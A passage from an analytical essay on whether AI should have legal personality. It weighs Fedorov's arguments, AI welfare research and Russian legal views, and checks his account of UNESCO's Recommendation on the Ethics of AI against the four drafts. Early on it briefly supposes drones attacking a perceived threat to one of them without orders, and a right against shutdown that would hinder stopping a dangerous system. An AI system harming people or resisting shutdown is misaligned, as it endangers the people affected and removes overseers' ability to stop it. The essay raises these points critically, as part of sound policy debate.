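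Fedorov's example depends very little on AI having rights. Armies already destroy homes with drones that have no rights, and a group with enough armed drones could terrorise people without needing a legal excuse. AI rights might give them one, since many legal systems allow more force in defence of a person than in defence of property. But the force must still be proportionate, and burning down a home to save a drone would hardly qualify. For AI rights to lead to the fire, Fedorov also needs a government that ranks machines above people, which would be terrifying whether or not AI had rights.

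Fedorov didn't discuss another possibility, that a group of drones with no self and no rights, instructed to keep all its members working, might attack a threat to one of them without anyone ordering it. Rights wouldn't cause such an attack, but they could make it harder to stop. People shut down a dangerous system by pulling the plug, which Fedorov mocks as a punishment, and they might have to go to court first if AI had a right not to be switched off. That is a good reason to refuse AI that particular right, but it has no bearing on other rights, such as owning property or having some protection against cruelty.

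### Must AI remain an object of law?

By October 2023 Fedorov was describing the danger more soberly, as a threat to human subjectivity if AI stopped being an object of law. Pankova doesn't record how he thought this would happen, and companies are a counterexample. Lawmakers made companies subjects of law long ago, and people are still subjects too, although few people can match the influence of large companies.

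AI might be different because it is so easy to copy. If every copy of a program had a vote, whoever controlled the copies could quickly make enough of them to outvote everyone else. This would threaten people's standing, and it resembles the regime "controlled by a group of people" that Fedorov described in 2020. But this is an argument against giving AI votes, and AI could be a legal person without a vote, as companies are.

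Filipova and Koroteev offer another way to defend him. If lawmakers granted legal personality to anything conscious or intelligent enough, somebody could ask whether every human being meets that standard. Small children and people in a coma have rights now without passing a test, and a test designed to admit machines might exclude some people. I think this is the best reading of Fedorov's remark, though the argument applies only to tests of ability. Lawmakers could instead grant AI systems legal personality through registration, as they do with companies, without changing the status of human beings.

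Russian lawyers who agree with Fedorov about today's AI don't all think the answer is permanent. Uvarkin bases legal personality on having a will and interests of one's own, which he says AI lacks however well it solves problems. He quotes the jurist Sergei Sarbash, who accepts that robots with free will and their own interests would be a new subject of civil law. Uvarkin allows that such AI is possible in theory, but says creating it wouldn't serve society, which is a reason not to build it but doesn't settle how to treat it if somebody does.

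### If a machine could suffer

All these arguments concern harm to people, whereas *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) considers harm that people might do to AI. It argues there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", meaning roughly that they pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and plans. Either property might be enough to make a system's interests matter for its own sake.

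The argument from consciousness starts with the widely held view that a conscious being matters morally. Several scientific theories tie consciousness to particular ways of processing information, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system, and developers may soon build AI that processes information in these ways. None of these steps is certain. Long, Sebo and colleagues think a non-negligible chance is enough to give AI companies a duty to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. They don't claim that any existing system is conscious, and they warn against both neglecting things that can be harmed and caring for things that can't.

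Fedorov's point about liability doesn't answer this, because deciding who should pay for a crash doesn't settle whether the machine that crashed could feel it. His denial that there is an "I" in the machine would be an answer if he had established it, but Long, Sebo and colleagues need only reasonable doubt about whether there is one. His only response to Tolstukhina on the suggestion that people shouldn't hurt AI was disbelief that speakers at high-level conferences were already making it.

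Uvarkin's better reply is that the law can protect something without making it a person. Russian law recognises that animals feel emotions and physical pain, and it forbids cruelty to them, yet they remain property and the duties fall on people. Lawmakers could do the same for AI, forbidding developers to treat a system in certain ways while making them pay for the harm it does, much as a dog's owner pays when the dog bites someone.

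Uvarkin is less convincing when he makes legal personality depend on being able to take part in mutual recognition. He cites a 2022 case in which a New York court refused to treat Happy, an elephant, as a legal person, on the ground that persons must be able to bear duties. But babies can't bear duties either, and they have rights from birth. His arrangement for animals doesn't depend on this argument, however, and Long, Sebo and colleagues could accept a similar arrangement, since their recommendations don't require legal personality for AI.

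So Fedorov could keep AI as an object of law and still accept that people might owe it something, but he would have to give up his confidence that the question is absurd. Someone other than the developer would also have to enforce the arrangement, because a company that found signs of suffering in a profitable system would have a strong reason not to look further. If the suffering were real, the company would once again be keeping the profit while the harm fell on someone else.

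## What the UNESCO drafts show about his account

Fedorov told Tolstukhina that he and his allies had already won two arguments about wording in the Ad Hoc Expert Group, which UNESCO had appointed to write the first draft of its Recommendation. Readers can check part of this against UNESCO's drafts, which fit his account of one argument fairly well and contain no trace of the other.

Fedorov and Tolstukhina record two arguments, the first about AI's status. Fedorov said that "a group of states" was trying to introduce the idea of AI as a "quasi-member of society", and that "we" had managed to remove any such insertions from the group's agenda. He also objected to the phrase "human-AI relationships", because "relationships" covers everything that can exist between two people. His side proposed "interactions", some foreign colleagues resisted, and "in the end, we managed to sort it out".

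He blamed support for AI subjectivity on corporate money and "a different system of values and culture". The supporters, he said, included several Asian countries that traditionally humanise inanimate objects, such as Japan, where people worship the spirits of mountains, trees and homes. He thought some countries might later legalise marriage with sex dolls. He said most states opposed AI subjectivity, partly out of self-regard, because they feared that humans would "cease to be the centre of the universe".

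All of this is Fedorov's account alone. Searches found no other member of the group who has described either argument in public.

### Four versions of the text

Fedorov's interview came out in Russian at the end of June 2020, so any removal he described had happened by then. Only UNESCO's first version, from May, predates the interview. Later versions can show whether the disputed wording came back, but not whether anyone had removed it.

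The experts revised their text after a public consultation that summer, producing UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 September 2020. Governments then negotiated online for one week in April and one in June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). On 25 June they approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The General Conference adopted the final version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), on 23 November. The numbers in the table are paragraph numbers.

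| Wording | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quasi" | None | None | None | None |
| "Members of society" | None | 44, meaning people | 44, meaning people | 44, meaning people |
| "Relationship" between people and AI | None | None, but 124 is ambiguous | None | None |
| "Interact-" between people and AI | 1, 21, 32, 62, 90 | 15, 52, 117, 123–127 | 15, 52, 104, 119, 125–129 | 15, 52, 104, 119, 125–129 |
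| No legal personality for AI | 94 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| "Ultimate" human responsibility | 28 | 36, 68 | 36, 68 | 36, 68 |
| "Anthropomorphi-" | None | 126 | 128 | 128 |

### The missing "quasi-member"

The phrase "quasi-member of society" does not appear in any of the four texts. The nearest match is in paragraph 44 of the September draft, where the experts wrote that "all members of society" should be able to make informed decisions about using AI. The equivalent sentence in the May draft has "citizens", so these members are human.

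This doesn't show that Fedorov made the argument up. He spoke of the group's agenda, not its draft, and somebody could have raised the idea in a call or a discussion paper that UNESCO never published. *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, IAMCR's copy of UNESCO's page on the process, records that more than 40 observers from member states and international bodies also attended the discussions of 20–24 April 2020 and sent the experts written comments.

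Those observers may explain why Fedorov talked about "states" when the group consisted of individual experts, or he may have treated each expert as speaking for a country, just as he spoke for his own. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the working document the experts received in April, describes the group as independent in deciding what to write.

The phrase also has a Japanese source. Article 9 of the *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society for AI researchers, requires AI to follow the same rules as JSAI's own members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The phrase is so odd that Fedorov is unlikely to have come up with it independently. Someone in or around the UNESCO talks probably had article 9 in mind, although Fedorov could also have come across it elsewhere. The annexes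 to the April working document are the next place to check, because they tabulate possible principles and list sources for the experts to consider.

### What this says about Japan

Article 9 of the JSAI guidelines only partly supports Fedorov's remark about Japan. JSAI's ethics committee drafted the guidelines in 2016 and took comments from members, the public and ethics specialists, and the society's board approved them in 2017. They are not government policy, so they can't show that Japan promoted the idea at UNESCO.

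Article 9 also gives AI a duty and doesn't mention rights. Fedorov inferred robot rights from the phrase "quasi-member of society". The inference is reasonable, because something that can have duties already looks like a subject. At a panel that JSAI reported on, AI ethics researcher Danit Gal similarly asked whether the article recognised AI as a member of society, with the rights and obligations that might bring. She also pointed out that people don't fully understand human intelligence, yet expect machines built in their image to be as accountable as humans.

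Fedorov's cultural explanation has even less support. Article 9 does not mention spirits or any tradition of humanising objects. Its drafters may just have wanted machines to follow the code their makers had agreed to. Supporting Fedorov's version would require evidence of what the drafters were thinking, and evidence that Japanese officials or experts took the idea to UNESCO for the same reason.

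The Japanese government's one documented role was to help pay for the drafting. In the April working document, UNESCO thanked it for "generous financial support" for that document and the work that followed. The first draft that Japan helped to fund advised governments not to give AI legal personality, so this support is poor evidence of the "big money" in Fedorov's story. The drafts don't show whether corporate money played a part. The experts warned in the preamble to the May version that competition could tie AI rules to "national and commercial interests", but they didn't link this to rights for machines.

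The working document's passage on the environment has a better example than Japan of a society treating a natural object as a subject. UNESCO noted there that some societies attribute agency to nature, and cited the Whanganui River, which New Zealand recognised in 2017 as a legal entity with rights and obligations. The experts therefore knew that a legislature could make a river a legal person when, about a month later, they advised against doing the same for AI.

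### "Relationships" and "interactions"

The drafts fit this part of Fedorov's account much better. In the May version, the experts always used "interaction" for what happens between people and AI. In the September version, they made explicit the contrast Fedorov said he wanted to draw. In paragraph 123 they ask governments for guidelines on "human-robot interactions and their impact on human-human relationships", and they use the same pair of terms in paragraph 117.

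It still doesn't prove that Fedorov got the word changed, because no published draft has "relationships" in that place. If an earlier text did have it, the author may not have meant romance or marriage. Philosophers of technology use "human–technology relations" to mean how people use a tool and how it changes what they see and do. One of them, Peter-Paul Verbeek, was among the six experts who coordinated the group's working groups. There is no evidence that he proposed the word, but someone with his background could have used it in this sense.

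One phrase that might have worried Fedorov appeared only after the interview. Paragraph 124 of the September draft lists "the promotion of diversity in relationships" among the values that should govern human-robot interactions. The equivalent paragraph of the June 2021 text, number 126, has only "the promotion of diversity". This could be a Russian victory, but by June 2021 the references to sexual orientation and gender identity had also gone from the paragraphs on dignity, inclusiveness and fairness. Governments that objected to those references could plausibly have objected to "diversity in relationships" for the same reason, rather than because of any concern about robots.

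Other changes between September 2020 and June 2021 also suited Fedorov's position:

- In paragraph 24, on peaceful coexistence, "non-humans" became "other living beings". The experts probably meant animals, since they had added animal welfare to the preamble in the same draft, but "non-humans" could include an AI system and "other living beings" can't.
- In paragraphs 40, 52 and 68, the "behaviour" of algorithms and AI systems became their "functioning", which is a word for machines.

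An earlier change matches his complaint that other countries relied on opinion instead of science. Between May and September 2020, the experts added a requirement to paragraph 26 that AI methods have "rigorous scientific foundations". The requirement concerns the choice of AI methods, whereas Fedorov was talking about how to make decisions on ethics. As with the other edits, the drafts don't show who asked for it.

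### Did most states oppose AI subjectivity?

The experts had largely settled the legal question in Fedorov's favour before he gave the interview. In paragraph 94 of the May version, they wrote "nor should a legal personality be given to an AI system". Six weeks later, he told Tolstukhina that it was important to keep AI subjectivity out of the UNESCO document, but he didn't mention that the experts had already rejected legal personality for AI systems in the draft.

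Paragraph 94 is weak evidence of what states thought, because experts wrote it and UNESCO warned on the cover that the text didn't necessarily represent member states' views. The 2021 negotiations are better evidence, because government representatives changed much of the draft but left the refusal of legal personality in paragraph 68 exactly as the experts had written it in September. Any state that wanted legal personality for AI had a chance to get the clause deleted, and none did. This is consistent with Fedorov's claim about a majority, although the drafts don't show how many states cared about the point or whether any argued for legal personality.

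### What the member states adopted

The adopted Recommendation is close to Fedorov's position on responsibility. Under paragraph 36, an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". By June 2021 the negotiators had added that, as a rule, people shouldn't hand over life-and-death decisions to AI. Paragraph 68 places ultimate responsibility with "natural or legal persons" and adds that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves".

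Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that people can always trace responsibility to a human being or to "existing legal entities". Without the word "existing", a government could comply by creating an electronic person and holding it responsible.

The Recommendation spreads responsibility more widely than Fedorov did. He spoke of the creator's responsibility, but paragraph 42 assigns responsibility and liability to "AI actors corresponding to their role". Paragraph 2 defines AI actors to include end-users as well as engineers and companies. This suits systems with several makers, but governments still have to work out each party's share.

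The member states agreed with Fedorov that anthropomorphism is a problem but chose a milder remedy. The Recommendation asks governments to raise awareness of it, "including in the language used" for AI, and to study its ethical implications, especially for children (paragraph 128). It also says users should be able to tell a machine from a living being, refuse to deal with the machine and ask for a human (paragraph 127). Fedorov wanted governments to prohibit such things as marriage with sex dolls before the idea spread. The Recommendation contains no such ban and says companion robots for adults and children need guidelines (paragraph 125).

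It also does not support his claim that technology is ethically neutral. In the April working document, UNESCO had twice told the experts that AI technologies "are not value-neutral". The member states accepted in paragraph 2 that algorithms can reproduce and reinforce existing biases.

Fedorov had hoped to keep AI subjectivity out of the document so that nobody could cite it as a precedent. He got more than that, because opponents of AI personhood can now cite paragraph 68. But governments apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", so a country could reject that advice and give an AI system legal personality without breaking a treaty.

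The biggest difference is over what AI is. Fedorov said there was no "I" in the machine. The member states didn't say this. In paragraph 2 they declined to give a single definition of AI and described it as systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which leaves open whether the systems are actually intelligent.

In May 2020 the experts wrote that AI could, in the long term, challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", and added "but this is not yet the case". By September they had replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the reassurance. The adopted text keeps that change, so it leaves open the possibility of such a challenge, which Fedorov's argument was meant to rule out.

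Paragraph 68 doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It rules out legal personality for them in a passage about liability, which is meant to ensure that a person or a company always answers for what an AI system does. A government could follow the paragraph fully and still protect AI systems from cruelty, as the law protects animals. Both Fedorov and someone who suspects that AI systems can suffer could therefore vote for it.
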